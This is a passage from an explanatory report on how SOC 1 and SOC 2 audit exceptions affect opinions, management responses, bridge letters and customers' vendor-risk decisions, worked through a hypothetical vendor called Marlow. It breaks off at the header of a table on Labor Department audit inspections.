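CBIZ reviewed 193 reports (120 SOC 1 and 73 SOC 2) for its 2024 edition. Of the 193, 54.9% had at least one exception, up from 51% a year earlier, and 10.9% had a qualified opinion, up from 8%.

Those percentages correspond to about 106 reports with exceptions and 21 with qualified opinions. If every qualified report had exceptions, then 85 of the 106 reports with exceptions, or about four in five, still had clean opinions. The share would be higher if some qualified reports had no exceptions, perhaps because the auditor could not get evidence. So in this sample, exceptions usually did not lead to a qualified opinion.

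The figures come from one firm, which does not explain how it chose the reports, and they are not split between SOC 1 and SOC 2, so the qualification rate for SOC 2 reports alone could be quite different. The rise from 8% to 10.9% means little, since a change from about 12 of 154 reports to 21 of 193 could often arise by chance. About 5% of the reports were Type I, which do not include tests of whether controls operated, so the share of Type II reports with exceptions is probably a few points above 54.9%. CBIZ's text and charts also differ slightly. For example, late removal of leavers' access accounts for 12% of exceptions in the text and 12.8% in the chart, and change management for 11.7% and 13.7%.

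CBIZ sorts opinions only into qualified and unqualified. It does not count adverse opinions or disclaimers separately, so readers cannot learn from the study how rare they are.

User access accounted for 32.1% of the reasons for qualification, business approvals and reviews for 25%, and change management for 14.3%. CBIZ names user access reviews specifically as the leading cause, ahead of business approvals, which led the year before. The percentages are consistent with 28 reasons in total, nine concerning user access and seven concerning approvals, which would make the lead only two. Even so, missed reviews like Marlow's in case B are a common reason for losing a clean opinion.

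Late removal of leavers' access is one of the four most common exceptions in the study, but it is not listed separately among the reasons for qualification. Some cases may be counted under "user access". The pattern would also fit Hauser's view that a couple of late removals seldom change an opinion alone.

The 2024 edition appears to be the latest, since the page for CBIZ's *2024 SOC Benchmark Report* (2025) lists no newer one. The page now carries a notice that CBIZ has become part of Grant Thornton's US business. In the more recent *Reimagining controls assurance with AI* (2026), KPMG found much the same overall trends in its 2025 data as the year before, and again names controls on system access as a material driver of both exceptions and report outcomes.

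### Clean opinions without reasons

Auditors have to explain why they qualify an opinion, but not why they leave it clean when they find exceptions. CBIZ identified this gap after finding reports that had clean opinions despite eight to ten exceptions, most of them under the same criteria or objectives. It asked for "greater transparency on conclusions" and repeated the request in *The Evolution of SOC Reporting* (2025).

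Few of the reports were troubling. CBIZ writes that many reports with high numbers of exceptions kept clean opinions, but it counts only two or three in which many exceptions concerned related objectives or criteria, such as setting up user accounts. It concedes that a report may not contain all the background. CBIZ saw the reports but not the auditors' working papers, so it could not tell whether those opinions were wrong. The request still deserves some weight, because CBIZ's affiliate issues SOC reports and would have to meet any new duty.

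Marlow shows why the missing explanation matters. In case A, the report has a clean opinion and an entry for two late removals in 25. Another auditor might have given the same opinion because an 8% failure rate seemed acceptable, without checking for a compensating control, and a third might have given it to avoid upsetting the client. A customer would see the same entry and opinion in all three reports, although nobody could have reached the records in case A and somebody might have in the other two.

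According to CBIZ, auditors used to have to say in their report that they could not test the controls under a criterion when most of them had no occasion to operate, as with minware's controls under CC6.5 (on disposing of equipment safely). Recent changes to the AICPA's guides removed this requirement. Auditors may still add an "emphasis of matter" paragraph to draw attention to something important, but only 5.2% of the reports in the study had one, and CBIZ expects the share to fall.

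### Why auditors prefer judgment to a cut-off

Auditors have good reasons to resist a fixed rule for qualifying opinions, though customers would find one easier to check. The AICPA could, for instance, require a qualification whenever a report has more than five exceptions, or whenever more than 5% of a sample fails. The main reason to resist such rules is that the same exceptions can be harmless in one case and serious in another. Marlow's two late removals are harmless in case A and serious in case B, so any rule that counts only late removals must get one of the cases wrong.

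A limit on the number of exceptions would also penalize vendors for being thorough. The SOC 2 reports in CBIZ's study had between 34 and 382 controls. If every control had a 2% chance of producing an exception, the smallest report would average fewer than one exception and the largest between seven and eight, even though both vendors operated their controls equally well. Vendors could improve their chances of staying under the limit by deleting backup controls, which protect customers when something else fails.

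A limit on the failure rate would favor vendors that make weaker promises, because a vendor that allows itself five days to close an account records fewer late closures than one that allows itself 24 hours.

The AICPA's guidance follows the auditors' view. The October 2022 edition of its guide, *SOC 2® Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization*, updated the advice on qualitative materiality, which means judging a failure by its nature as well as its size. For example, an open administrator account on a system holding customer records can matter more than a dozen late signatures on the staff handbook.

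Still, auditors already use numerical cut-offs to decide whether a single control worked, as Linford & Co does with its plan of 25, 40 and 60 items. The case for judgment is strongest at the next stage, where the auditor decides whether the remaining controls were enough to meet the criterion. Two competent auditors could disagree at that stage, and the vendor chooses its auditor.

None of these arguments justifies leaving out how the auditor used that judgment. In case A, one sentence would do: "We concluded that Marlow met CC6.2 because its IT team disabled the single sign-on accounts of all 25 leavers on the day they left." Auditors might object that the sentence would give unhappy customers something to sue over, but that objection applies equally to the explanation they must already give for a qualification. A more serious objection is that firms would soon settle on stock phrases such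 as "other controls mitigated the risk", which would tell customers almost nothing. A useful rule would have to require the auditor to name the other control and give the result of its test.

Any change in the standards would take years, and until then a customer who wants to know why an opinion stayed clean has to ask. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board is revising the general standards for examinations of this kind, including the one on opinions, and asked for comments by June 30, 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026). If the board approves the main proposal, it will apply to engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029, though auditors could adopt it sooner, according to RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards*.

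## What management says in response

The auditor does not have to explain why an exception left the opinion clean, but the vendor can explain the exception. Auditors call this explanation a management response, and it is optional. Schellman describes two schools of thought among vendors: some believe a reply only draws attention to the exception, and others believe the circumstances call for one. In practice the auditor will typically ask for a reply, according to Stavrakas (2021), in *What is Section 5 of the SOC 2?*

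### Where the reply appears, and who vouches for it

Audit firms disagree about where management's response belongs in the report. CertPro's *Common SOC 2 Audit Exceptions and How to Avoid Them* lists it as the last item of each exception's entry in Section 4, the auditor's table of tests and results. Stavrakas puts it in Section 5, the optional last part, which the vendor writes. Moschella's *Management Responses in Section IV of Service Organization Control Type 2 Reports* also puts it there.

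Management's response more likely belongs in Section 5. An appendix to the AICPA's SOC 1 guide, *Illustrative Type 1 Service Auditor's Report and Management's Assertion*, uses the label "Other Information Not Covered by the Service Auditor's Report", which is close to the title Moschella gives for Section 5. ATPI, OneTrust and the British cloud hosting company ANS (2025) all put their replies there. Each vendor reprinted the auditor's test and result alongside its reply, which may be why people think the reply is part of the test table. The auditors of ANS and OneTrust both wrote in their opinions that they had not applied their examination procedures to the responses.

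According to Stavrakas, the auditor doesn't ask for evidence to support management's responses, but does check that the section containing them is accurate and not misleading before issuing the report. Moschella writes that if the auditor finds a material misstatement of fact, the auditor will require the vendor to change it. If the vendor refuses, the auditor either points out the misstatement in the signed auditor's report or withdraws from the engagement.

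This check works only where the auditor already has evidence. The auditor could use the access log to dispute a false claim by Marlow that the IT team had closed both late accounts within 24 hours. But an auditor who tested 25 of the 600 leavers would have no grounds to object if Marlow claimed that the team had closed every other leaver's account on time.

### A useful reply and an evasive one

A customer needs to know what caused the exception, how often it happened across the whole population, and whether harm followed. The customer also needs to know what the vendor changed, when, and how it will check whether the change worked.

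A management response can easily leave out how many items failed across the whole population. In Stavrakas's model example, the auditor finds one unencrypted workstation in a sample of ten. By the method used earlier for Marlow's leavers, that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39%. The vendor then inspects every workstation, finds no others unencrypted, and adds that the user of the unencrypted one had no access to client data. Moschella's model reply is weaker on this point because the vendor has repaired the sampled workstations but has only "developed plans" to check the rest, so a reader still doesn't know how many had the problem.

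When an account was left open too long, Linford & Co suggests checking the person's last login date and, if they logged in after the account should have been closed, reviewing the activity logs to see whether they did any harm.

Suppose Marlow is in the position of case B, where no other control kept leavers out of the personnel records. It would answer the missed quarterly reviews separately. A useful reply about the two late removals might read:

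> Our personnel team used to email the IT team when someone left, and it sent both of these emails late. We compared leaving dates with account records for all 600 people who left during the year and found that 41 of them, including these two, had their accounts removed late. The longest delay was 19 days. Login records show that none of the 41 signed in after leaving. On February 1 we replaced the emails with a link that closes accounts automatically when employment ends. Every Monday our security manager checks the previous week's leavers against the list of open accounts.

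An evasive reply might read:

> Management acknowledges the finding. Two accounts stayed active slightly longer than intended because of an isolated administrative oversight. We take security seriously and are not aware of any impact on customers. Plans to strengthen the process are to be determined.

| | Useful reply | Evasive reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Late emails from the personnel team | "An isolated administrative oversight" |
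| Number | 41 of 600 | The two that the auditor had already found |
| Harm | Nobody signed in, according to login records | "Not aware of any impact" |
| Fix and date | Automatic closure from February 1 | "To be determined" |
| Check on the fix | Weekly comparison by a named role | None |

The evasive reply sounds calmer, but it contains almost nothing a customer could check. By calling the exception "isolated", Marlow makes a claim about 575 leavers whose accounts nobody examined. "Not aware of any impact" would be true even if nobody at Marlow had opened the login records. The auditor should probably object to "slightly longer", since the IT team took 11 days over one account after promising 24 hours. Mannepalli (2025), writing as a vendor reviewer in *SOC 2 Reports*, treats replies such as "plans TBD" as a red flag.

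Published replies tend to give only some of the details a reader would want. OneTrust's auditor found that one of 25 sampled new employees had not completed security training. Managers traced this to a lapse in enrollment and listed three changes: automatic enrollment, training for the personnel team, and internal audit checks. But they did not give dates for the changes, or say how many other new employees had missed the training or whether the lapse had caused harm.

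ANS's auditor found that none of 25 sampled employees had made their annual acknowledgment of the staff handbook. Managers replied that "gaps often occur due to sickness and maternity". If the auditor chose the 25 at random, the true failure rate was very likely 89% or more, which is too high for sickness and maternity leave to explain.

### Why a fix has to wait for the next report

Marlow's new link started on February 1, a month after the tested year ended. No employee who left during that year had gone through it, so the auditor had nothing to sample, and the promise went into Section 5 untested.

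Customers will get their first independent evidence about the fix from the next report, which will cover the following January to December and will probably come out about a year after the fix. A customer worried about a late removal in January of the first year will wait about 25 months for that evidence.

Even then the evidence may be weak. Suppose the auditor samples 25 leavers again and finds no late removals. If the link had made no difference and 41 in 600 removals were still late, a random sample of 25 would include no late removals about one time in six.

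In ANS (2024), the auditor also found that none of 25 sampled employees had acknowledged the handbook, and managers replied that they were looking to build the acknowledgment into annual staff reviews. A year later, managers wrote that they did ask for it in those reviews, but the auditor again found that none of 25 sampled employees had given it. An unacknowledged handbook is a much smaller matter than an open account, and the 2025 opinion was clean. But a customer would have to read both reports to learn that the plan had failed.

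A vendor that acts early can get some evidence into the current report. According to Stavrakas, if the vendor introduces a new control during the period and adds it to the scope, the auditor's tests in Section 4 cover it, even if it operated for only part of the period. The vendor's reply can then refer to that test.

The auditor can also check what happened to the failed items afterwards. In Schellman's example, a daily processing job fails, an operator reruns it within hours, and the auditor can confirm the rerun from the system log. This shows that the vendor dealt with those failures, but the cause may remain. At ATPI, two of five sampled new employees had not acknowledged the handbook when they joined. The auditor did some subsequent testing, but the fix for the cause, a tick-box in a new personnel system, was not yet in place. Managers expected to have the documents loaded by September,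 about half a year after the period ended.

### Bridge letters

Marlow's report covers the year to December 31. A customer whose financial year ends on March 31 also needs to know about the next three months, long before the next report is due. Vendors cover the gap with a bridge letter, also called a gap letter. According to CompliancePoint's *What is a SOC 2 Bridge Letter?*, it gives the dates of the last report and any significant changes since then to systems, controls or staff, and states either that the controls are still effective or what has changed. It typically covers no more than three months.

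The vendor signs the bridge letter on its own letterhead. Linford & Co.'s *What Are Bridge (aka Gap) Letters* explains that the auditor does not sign because it has tested no controls since the audit period ended and cannot know for certain whether they have changed. The letter therefore contains no test results and no audit opinion, as Grant Thornton's *How bridge letters help mind the gap between audit periods* notes. The template in Bright Defense's *What is a SOC 2 Bridge Letter?* has the vendor tell customers this, and it includes a space for control failures and security incidents, where the vendor writes "None" if that is accurate.

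Some of the language around these letters encourages customers to expect more. The software company Salesforce issues them each quarter to accompany its SOC 1 report, and its page *SOC 1 Bridge (Gap) Letter* describes them as providing "assurance coverage". In *SOC 2 Type II FY26 Auditor vs. Bridge Letter Auditor Mismatch*, a post on the forum of the login service Auth0, a customer asked why one accounting firm had signed the report and another appeared to have issued the bridge letter. The customer's compliance team preferred the same auditor for both, although no auditor vouches for an ordinary bridge letter.

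A letter is less useful the longer the gap it covers. Mannepalli recommends asking for one if, for example, it is April 2025 and the latest report covers a period that ended in June 2024. That gap is more than nine months, about three times what CompliancePoint considers typical. At Marlow's rate of departures, roughly 450 people would leave in nine months without any independent check on their accounts.

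### Pressure on the wording

The vendor sees the auditor's findings before the report is final and can dispute them. CertPro gives good reasons to dispute a finding, such as the auditor misreading the evidence or not considering all of it. But the vendor can also argue that a real deviation should not count, or that the auditor should describe it more gently.

Under the PCAOB interpretation on financial controls, auditors must report relevant exceptions even if the vendor achieved the objective, which limits what a vendor can gain this way. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) once opposed a similar requirement in a draft standard, arguing that if the vendor had achieved the objective, deviations in a process that the vendor neither relied on nor described would add "confusing and unnecessary detail". That is reasonable for a process outside the description, but it is a poor reason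 to leave out a failed control that the vendor did describe, because a customer may be relying on that control even if the auditor found others that achieved the objective.

An auditor's wording can be unhelpful even if nobody pressed the auditor for it. ATPI's auditor wrote that subsequent testing "disclosed that personnel were required to acknowledge the employee handbook". A reader cannot tell whether the two employees had since acknowledged it.

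Vendors have more say over how their controls are worded, and can rewrite one so that it rarely fails. If Marlow promised to disable accounts "in a timely manner" instead of within 24 hours, the auditor would have no deadline to compare with the log and would have to decide whether 11 days was timely. ATPI's handbook control requires an acknowledgment only when someone is hired, while ANS's requires one every year. ANS could have avoided its exception by adopting ATPI's wording, but to its credit it kept the annual requirement and reported the failure twice. OneTrust's control required training "upon hire", but its new procedure mentions 30 days, so the control in next year's report may be looser.

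Rewriting a control is sometimes sensible. CertPro advises vendors to set deadlines they can meet for fixing security weaknesses. A 24-hour promise that staff routinely break is no use to customers. Pivot Point Security, a consultancy, adds that unnecessary controls raise the cost of the examination. A vendor with a good reason to loosen a control can explain it in Section 5, where customers can judge it.

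### What candor costs the vendor

Marlow's useful reply includes a damaging number that the evasive reply leaves out. Suppose a competitor also had 600 leavers and two late removals in a sample of 25, but never checked the rest. A buyer skimming both reports would see 41 late removals at Marlow and two at the competitor. If Marlow lost the sale as a result, its managers would have little incentive to do a full count next year.

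CertPro acknowledges that sales teams worry about exceptions, but says that well-managed ones rarely affect deals. It sells SOC 2 examinations and gives no figures, so its claim is weak evidence. Pivot Point argues that management's responses save vendors from answering the same questions repeatedly, and that a report with no exceptions may make customers wonder whether the audit was rigorous. Both benefits depend on customers reading the report closely.

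A buyer who rejected every vendor with an exception would rule out about half the market, by CBIZ's figures, and would favor vendors whose auditors tested less. Asking the competitor for its own full count would be fairer to Marlow.

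## How a customer should read exceptions and act on them

Two customers can read about the same late removals at Marlow and reasonably act differently. Suppose Ashby, a retailer with 3,000 staff, is about to move its payroll data, including salaries and bank account numbers, to Marlow. Dunmore, a museum, uses the same Marlow application only to publish its careers page, so it sends Marlow only public marketing text. Both receive Marlow's report in early March.

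Most published advice on reading these reports comes from accounting firms and security consultants, who draw on experience rather than on tests of which steps catch the most problems. The order of the steps still matters, because exceptions are only worth weighing if the report covers the right product.

### Check the firm, the scope and the dates

A customer should start by checking the firm that signed the opinion. Accounting firms undergo peer review, in which another firm inspects a selection of their work, and the AICPA lets anyone look up the results. Mannepalli looks for a "Pass" with a recent date. One of his vendors had a strong-looking report from a firm that had not passed a review in years.

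Fractional CISO's *How to read a SOC 2 Report* adds that an auditor whose clients include companies like Amazon's cloud business or Google is probably thorough. That is reasonable, but it would count against good small firms, so the customer should also look at how the auditor tested the controls. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* warns that automated compliance tools may confirm that a control exists without addressing whether it works. A report has the same weakness if the auditor tested most controls only by reading a policy, whoever signed it.

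The customer then checks that the report covers the service it is buying. Mannepalli once assumed that a cloud backup vendor's report covered mobile access, but it did not, and he now asks vendors to confirm the coverage in writing. The SANS guide also warns about a system description that never mentions Amazon when the customer knows that the vendor runs its application on Amazon's cloud. The auditor may have examined a different application.

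Ashby would check that Marlow's description covers the personnel application and any separate tool that sends payroll files to Ashby's bank. If the boundary excludes that tool, the lack of exceptions about it is not evidence that its controls worked. Deloitte's *Reviewing third-party SOC reports* warns against the opposite mistake of treating the whole report as relevant when the customer uses only some of the services.

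The cover page gives the dates the report covers, so an expired period is easy to spot. In early March, Marlow's report is about two months out of date, and a bridge letter is probably enough. By November the gap would be more than ten months. For long gaps, Deloitte suggests monitoring the vendor more closely, getting evidence that the controls are still working, or asking the vendor to have its auditor do more testing. A customer with enough influence can also ask the vendor to change the period that future reports cover.

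A carved-out host, such as a cloud provider whose servers Marlow rents, is harder to notice because its exceptions don't appear in Marlow's table. Marlow's system description reveals the carve-out if it lists controls that Marlow assumes the host operates. Deloitte recommends using that list to find the relevant parts of the host's own report. Fractional CISO thinks a separate review matters most when the host is small or little known. If Ashby's file contains Marlow's report but nothing from the host, Ashby probably hasn't reviewed the host.

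### Read the opinion, then find every exception

Published guides mislead readers about both unqualified ("clean") and qualified opinions. According to the SANS guide, a clean opinion means that the auditor found no issues, and a qualified one means that the auditor found at least one, which could be as small as a new employee who skipped training. But about four in five of the reports with exceptions in CBIZ's sample had clean opinions. A reader who took the SANS guide literally would stop at the clean opinion in case A, although the guide later tells readers to look for exceptions in the table.

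Fractional CISO tells readers to review the exceptions even when the opinion is clean, but it also equates a qualified opinion with non-compliance and advises anyone who cares about security to avoid the vendor. If Dunmore followed that advice in case B, it would give up a suitable supplier over a weakness that could do it little harm. It is better to use a qualified opinion to find out which criterion the vendor failed and whether the customer depends on it.

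The customer should go down the results column and mark every row where the auditor wrote something other than "No exceptions noted" or similar wording. This is more reliable than searching the report for the word "exception", because most rows contain such wording. The customer should also mark controls that had no occasion to operate, which may be worded like Mannepalli's example, "Incident response not reviewed due to no incidents", and note any security incidents in the system description.

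Some auditors include a list of exceptions, which Fractional CISO considers a convenient cross-check. The vendor's replies are a poor substitute for the list because they are optional, and a reader who relies only on them may miss exceptions the vendor chose not to discuss.

Deloitte and Mannepalli both suggest using generative AI to summarize long reports. Mannepalli advises comparing the summary with the report in case the model has invented a finding. But checking each finding in the summary will not reveal any that the model left out, so somebody still has to read the whole results column.

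### Match each exception to the customer's own use

For each exception, the customer needs to know which system the control covered, what data the customer keeps there, and what someone could do with that data if the control failed. In case B, a former Marlow employee whose account was still open could read the salaries of Ashby's staff, and might also be able to change a bank account number so that someone's wages went to the wrong person.

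Dunmore's text is public, so the harm could come from someone changing it rather than reading it. A former employee could replace the link for job applicants with a link to a fake form that collects their personal details. Dunmore still has some risk, though much less than Ashby.

This assessment includes the customer's own controls. Deloitte recommends listing the controls that the vendor expects customers to operate, and considering any weakness in them together with exceptions in the same area. For example, Marlow might expect Ashby to close the accounts of Ashby's personnel staff when they leave. If both companies are slow to close leavers' accounts, former employees of both may be able to open the same records. Mannepalli blames the 2024 breach of customer data held with Snowflake, a cloud data company, partly on customers who had not changed weak default settings.

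A control can also work as designed and still be too weak. An auditor may find no deviations from a vendor's password policy even though the policy allows shorter passwords than the customer would accept. Mannepalli keeps a checklist of the controls he considers critical and compares each report with it.

This step has gone wrong if the customer's notes rate an exception "low" or "high" without mentioning the customer's data. Someone who read the report without knowing what the customer uses the vendor for could have given the same rating.

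### Judge the cause, the frequency and the safeguards

The cause of an exception helps predict what else has failed. If Marlow's personnel team was late telling IT about leavers, other tasks that depend on the same messages, such as collecting laptops, probably also ran late, even if the auditor never tested them.

Two failures in 25 are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 23%, and Ashby should use that figure until Marlow supplies a full count. Fractional CISO would forgive occasional administrative slips, such as a missing ticket for a change in someone's access, but it treats several or repeated small slips as a sign of weak management. It also worries about vendors that take too long to fix known vulnerabilities.

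Deloitte advises looking for other controls in the report that reduce the risk, and for any work the vendor or auditor did to find out whether the exception led to harm. A compensating control should have its own row in the table, with a test and a result.

The reply itself deserves weight only for details that the customer could check, such as a full count or the date of a fix.

The customer should then look up the same control in last year's report. Mannepalli once flagged a vendor that had access control problems in several audits, which he considered systemic. Suppose Marlow had one late removal in a sample of 25 last year and two in a sample of 25 this year. The increase means little, because if 6% of removals were late in both years, random samples of that size would contain more failures in the second year about 38% of the time. But the recurrence is informative, particularly if Marlow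 said last year that it had fixed the problem.

A customer that keeps only the latest report can't make this comparison, and a new customer has to ask for the earlier one.

### Decide what to do

A customer has at least seven options, and it can combine several of them.

| Decision | What speaks for it |
|---|---|
| Accept the exception | The failure could do the customer little harm, or the auditor tested another control that does the same job |
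| Ask questions | A missing fact could change the decision, and the vendor probably knows it |
| Add a control on the customer's side | The customer can prevent or notice the harm itself |
| Write a fix date into the contract | The failure matters, the fix is credible but unfinished, and the customer is about to sign or renew |
| Limit the data shared | The service is still useful without the most sensitive data |
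| Delay | The customer has not sent its data yet, and evidence about the fix will arrive soon |
| Refuse or leave | The harm would be serious, nothing else limits it, and the vendor will not explain it or has failed to fix it before |

Accepting an exception is often right, because every vendor carries some risk. According to Mannepalli, Twilio, a communications company, had a Type II report in 2022, and attackers still got into its systems by tricking employees with text messages. When Mannepalli accepts a weakness, he records it and sometimes adds monitoring at his own company.

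Asking the vendor questions takes little effort, but it can become a way to put off deciding. The customer should set a deadline for the answers and settle in advance which ones would make it reject the vendor.

A contract can require a fix only if the vendor agrees to the clause, and a small customer may be unable to make a large vendor agree. In guidance published in 2023, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other US bank regulators suggest that a bank with little bargaining power consider whether the remaining risk is acceptable, use another vendor, or do the work itself. They also say that banks may sometimes get better terms by negotiating as a group. The best time to ask for contract terms is before signing, since a customer without a contractual right to audit may, as Deloitte notes, be unable to do its own checks later.

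Limiting the data sent to a vendor suits customers that need only part of its service. Ashby could keep bank account numbers in its own payroll system and send Marlow only names, job titles, and salaries. A former Marlow employee could still read the salaries, but could no longer redirect anyone's wages.

An existing customer may reasonably accept an exception that would put off a new one, provided that it takes steps to reduce the risk. Leaving a vendor is harder than turning one down, because the customer has to move its data and retrain its staff.

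### The same exception, two customers

In case A, the auditor gave a clean opinion because Marlow had closed both leavers' single sign-on accounts on time. Ashby checks the table to confirm that the auditor tested single sign-on and found no exceptions. If the report does not make clear whether the application accepts any other login, Ashby asks Marlow. Once Marlow confirms that it doesn't, Ashby accepts the exception and moves its payroll data as planned. Dunmore accepts the exception without asking anything.

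In case B, the auditor qualified the opinion over the late removals and the missed account reviews. Suppose Marlow sent the useful reply, with the full count of 41 late removals, the check for sign-ins, and the automatic closure of accounts from February 1. That reply answers much of what Ashby wants to know about leavers, but the count covers only people who left during the year. Someone who left earlier might still have an open account, and the reviews that should have caught it were missed.

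Ashby therefore sends these questions and asks for answers within two weeks:

1. Which systems could the 41 leavers still have opened after they left, and would our records be in any of them?
2. Which records did you search for sign-ins, and do they cover the whole period during which each account stayed open?
3. Which two quarterly reviews did managers miss, and why?
4. Since then, has anyone compared all open accounts with a current list of staff and contractors? How many accounts should not have been open, and how long had they been open?
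5. Can one person at Marlow change an employee's bank account number without anyone else's approval?
6. Please send a list of everyone who has left since February 1, with the time each person's employment ended and the time their account closed. You can replace the names with numbers.
7. Did last year's report include an exception for either control? Please send us that report.
8. Will your auditor test the automatic closure this year, and when do you expect to issue the next report?

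These questions require dates, numbers, and documents because a vendor can answer "Have you fixed this?" with a plain yes. Some vendors will refuse to share parts of their records and may have a legitimate reason. Ashby could then offer to look at the list on a call instead of keeping a copy.

The list in question 6 is particularly useful because it covers every leaver and will be ready almost a year before next year's report, though no auditor will have checked it. At Marlow's usual rate of departures, about 120 people would leave between February 1 and April 15. If 41 in 600 removals were still late, the chance of finding no late removals among those 120 would be about one in 5,000, compared with one in six for a sample of 25 in next year's report.

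Ashby postpones its move from April 1 to May 1 so that it can see the list first. It asks Marlow to agree in the contract to put the application behind single sign-on by June 30 and to send Ashby the result of each quarterly review. Ashby also adds its own control by having its payroll staff phone employees to confirm any new bank account before paying wages into it. If Marlow reports that a former employee did sign in, or that nobody has yet compared the open accounts with the staff list, Ashby will keep its data out until Marlow has dealt with the problem.

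If Marlow sent the evasive reply, Ashby would send similar questions, starting with the full count, and refuse if the second reply were no better.

Dunmore accepts the exceptions in case B whichever reply it gets. It keeps a copy of its text, and someone compares the live page with the copy every Monday. It might ask Marlow who can edit the page, but it has no reason to insist on quarterly reviews. The museum would need to change its decision if it began collecting job applications through the page, because Marlow would then hold applicants' personal data.

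### Record the decision and follow it up

Deloitte recommends a table of exceptions with the customer's conclusion on each. Ashby's entry for the late removals in case B might look like this.

| Item | Ashby's record |
|---|---|
| Report | Marlow, Type II, January 1 to December 31, qualified on CC6.2 |
| Exception | 2 of 25 leavers' accounts disabled late; Marlow's own count is 41 of 600 |
| Our data at risk | Salaries and bank account numbers of 3,000 staff |
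| Other controls | None tested; managers missed two of four account reviews |
| Decision | Delay to May 1; contract clause on single sign-on; confirm bank changes by phone |
| Reviewed by | Head of IT security, March 3 |
| Approved by | Finance director, March 20 |
| Next checks | Leavers list, April 15; single sign-on, June 30; next report, February |

The names and dates are the easiest part to leave out. If a file contains Marlow's report but no name, date, or conclusion, it doesn't show whether someone accepted the risk or nobody read the report. If a former Marlow employee later changed a bank account number, Ashby could not tell which had happened.

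The last row lists the tasks that follow from the decision. If Marlow has not introduced single sign-on by June 30, Ashby can use the clause in its contract, but only if somebody is responsible for checking on that date. A customer should also review an old decision when it starts using the vendor for something new, as Dunmore would if it began collecting applications.

### Duties to review vendors' reports

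Some customers have to oversee their vendors, though the rules differ in how directly they refer to audit reports. US banks have detailed guidance from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Their *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) says that a bank choosing a vendor "may consider reviewing" SOC reports. The bank may then consider whether the reports' scope and results are relevant to the work, or suggest that the vendor needs more scrutiny. For vendors already in use, the guidance gives "material or repeat audit findings" as an example of the concerns that monitoring allows a bank to escalate. It also lists records that support good oversight, including the results of checks on vendors and plans for fixing problems.

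The guidance is not binding, but banks must operate safely and obey the law even when a vendor does the work, and examiners review how they manage vendors. A bank that ignored a qualified opinion on a system holding its customers' data would not break a rule about SOC reports, but it might have trouble convincing an examiner that it was managing the risk.

The guidance may soon become looser. On September 11, 2026, the three regulators and the National Credit Union Administration proposed a replacement. They are accepting comments until December 16 (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The 2023 version applies until they adopt a final text (National Law Review, *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

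According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal drops the detailed lists of factors for contracts and monitoring, and examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. Banks would remain liable for what their vendors do. According to the National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal also makes accepting leftover risk a separate part of the process, and the agencies recognize that a bank may lack the leverage to reduce that risk. A vendor's use of a subcontractor would not create a presumption that the bank must oversee the subcontractor directly. A bank could then rely more on the vendor's oversight of a carved-out host, though the host's exceptions would be just as relevant to the bank's data.

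The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards* also require US banks to have contracts that oblige vendors with access to customer information to take appropriate steps to protect it.

European Union law makes several of the checks on scope and dates compulsory for financial firms. The rules are in Delegated Regulation 2024/1773, which supplements the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on technology risk in finance. Under the text in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, a firm may not rely solely on certifications or audit reports over time. If it uses a vendor's audit report, it must make sure that the report covers the systems and key controls the firm has identified, assess the content thoroughly, and verify that the report is not obsolete. It must also ensure that future reports cover the key systems,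 according to the copy on Lexaris.

Companies subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act must assess and monitor vendors that affect their financial statements. Deloitte reports that auditors are pressing these companies to look more closely at SOC reports. If Ashby were listed on a US stock exchange, this duty would cover its payroll, and it would probably need Marlow's SOC 1 report on financial controls as well as the SOC 2 report.

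A customer that undergoes its own SOC 2 examination must also meet criterion CC9.2, which reads, "The entity assesses and manages risks associated with vendors and business partners" (quoted in Harvey, 2019, *SOC 2 Academy*). The AICPA's points of focus for the criterion include assessing those risks periodically. Many companies could reasonably choose reading vendors' SOC reports as their control, though neither the criterion nor the points of focus require it. Suppose Ashby had promised that its security team would review every critical vendor's report each year. If the team read Marlow's report but kept no record of the review, Ashby could receive an exception of its own.

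## Evidence on whether customers read the exceptions

Ashby could question Marlow only because someone had read the whole results table. Many people in the industry doubt that customers usually do this. *SOC 2 Report*, a guide from CertPro, which sells the examinations, begins by claiming that "most organizations that request a SOC 2 report have never actually read one".

No known study has measured how many customers read the exceptions. The closest data come from government inspections of auditors who were supposed to read SOC 1 reports. The other evidence is mostly the opinion of practitioners, many of whom have something to sell.

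The claim also covers several habits. A customer might file the report without opening it, read only the opinion, or read every exception and do nothing about it. If auditors listed the exceptions next to the opinion, that would help customers who read only the opinion, but not those who never open the report.

### A gap in the research

In February 2025, two accounting professors and two practitioners discussed SOC 2 at an academic conference. One of the practitioners, Halterman, had chaired the AICPA's task force until 2024. The slides, University of Waterloo's *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (2025), describe academic research on the subject as rare and articles in practitioner journals as mostly opinion. The panel suggested research topics, including how users check a report's quality, "fake reports", and the causes of security incidents at companies that had a SOC 2 report.

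A panel is not a systematic literature search, and someone may have published a study since. But Halterman would probably have known of any substantial earlier research on readers.

Such a study would not be hard to design. Many vendors share their reports through web portals, and the portal's operator could log which pages each customer opened. The logs would show whether anyone reached the results table, but not whether they understood it. A researcher could also give two groups of procurement staff the same report, with Marlow's exceptions from case B added to one group's copy. If both groups approved the vendor equally often, the exceptions did not affect their decisions.

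### Auditors who should have read SOC 1 reports

US retirement plans often pay an outside company to keep participants' accounts. That company supplies a SOC 1 report, and the plan's auditor should read it before relying on the company's controls. The Labor Department occasionally takes a random sample of plan audits and inspects the working papers, in which auditors record what they did.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Audit Quality Study* (2023) examined 307 audits of plan years that began in 2020. The department's *Assessing the Quality of Employee Benefit Plan Audits* (2015) examined 400 audits from the 2011 filing year. The table gives the number of times staff recorded each major failing. One audit can appear in more than one row.

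| Failing recorded in the auditor's files | 2011 (400 audits) | 2020 (307 audits) |
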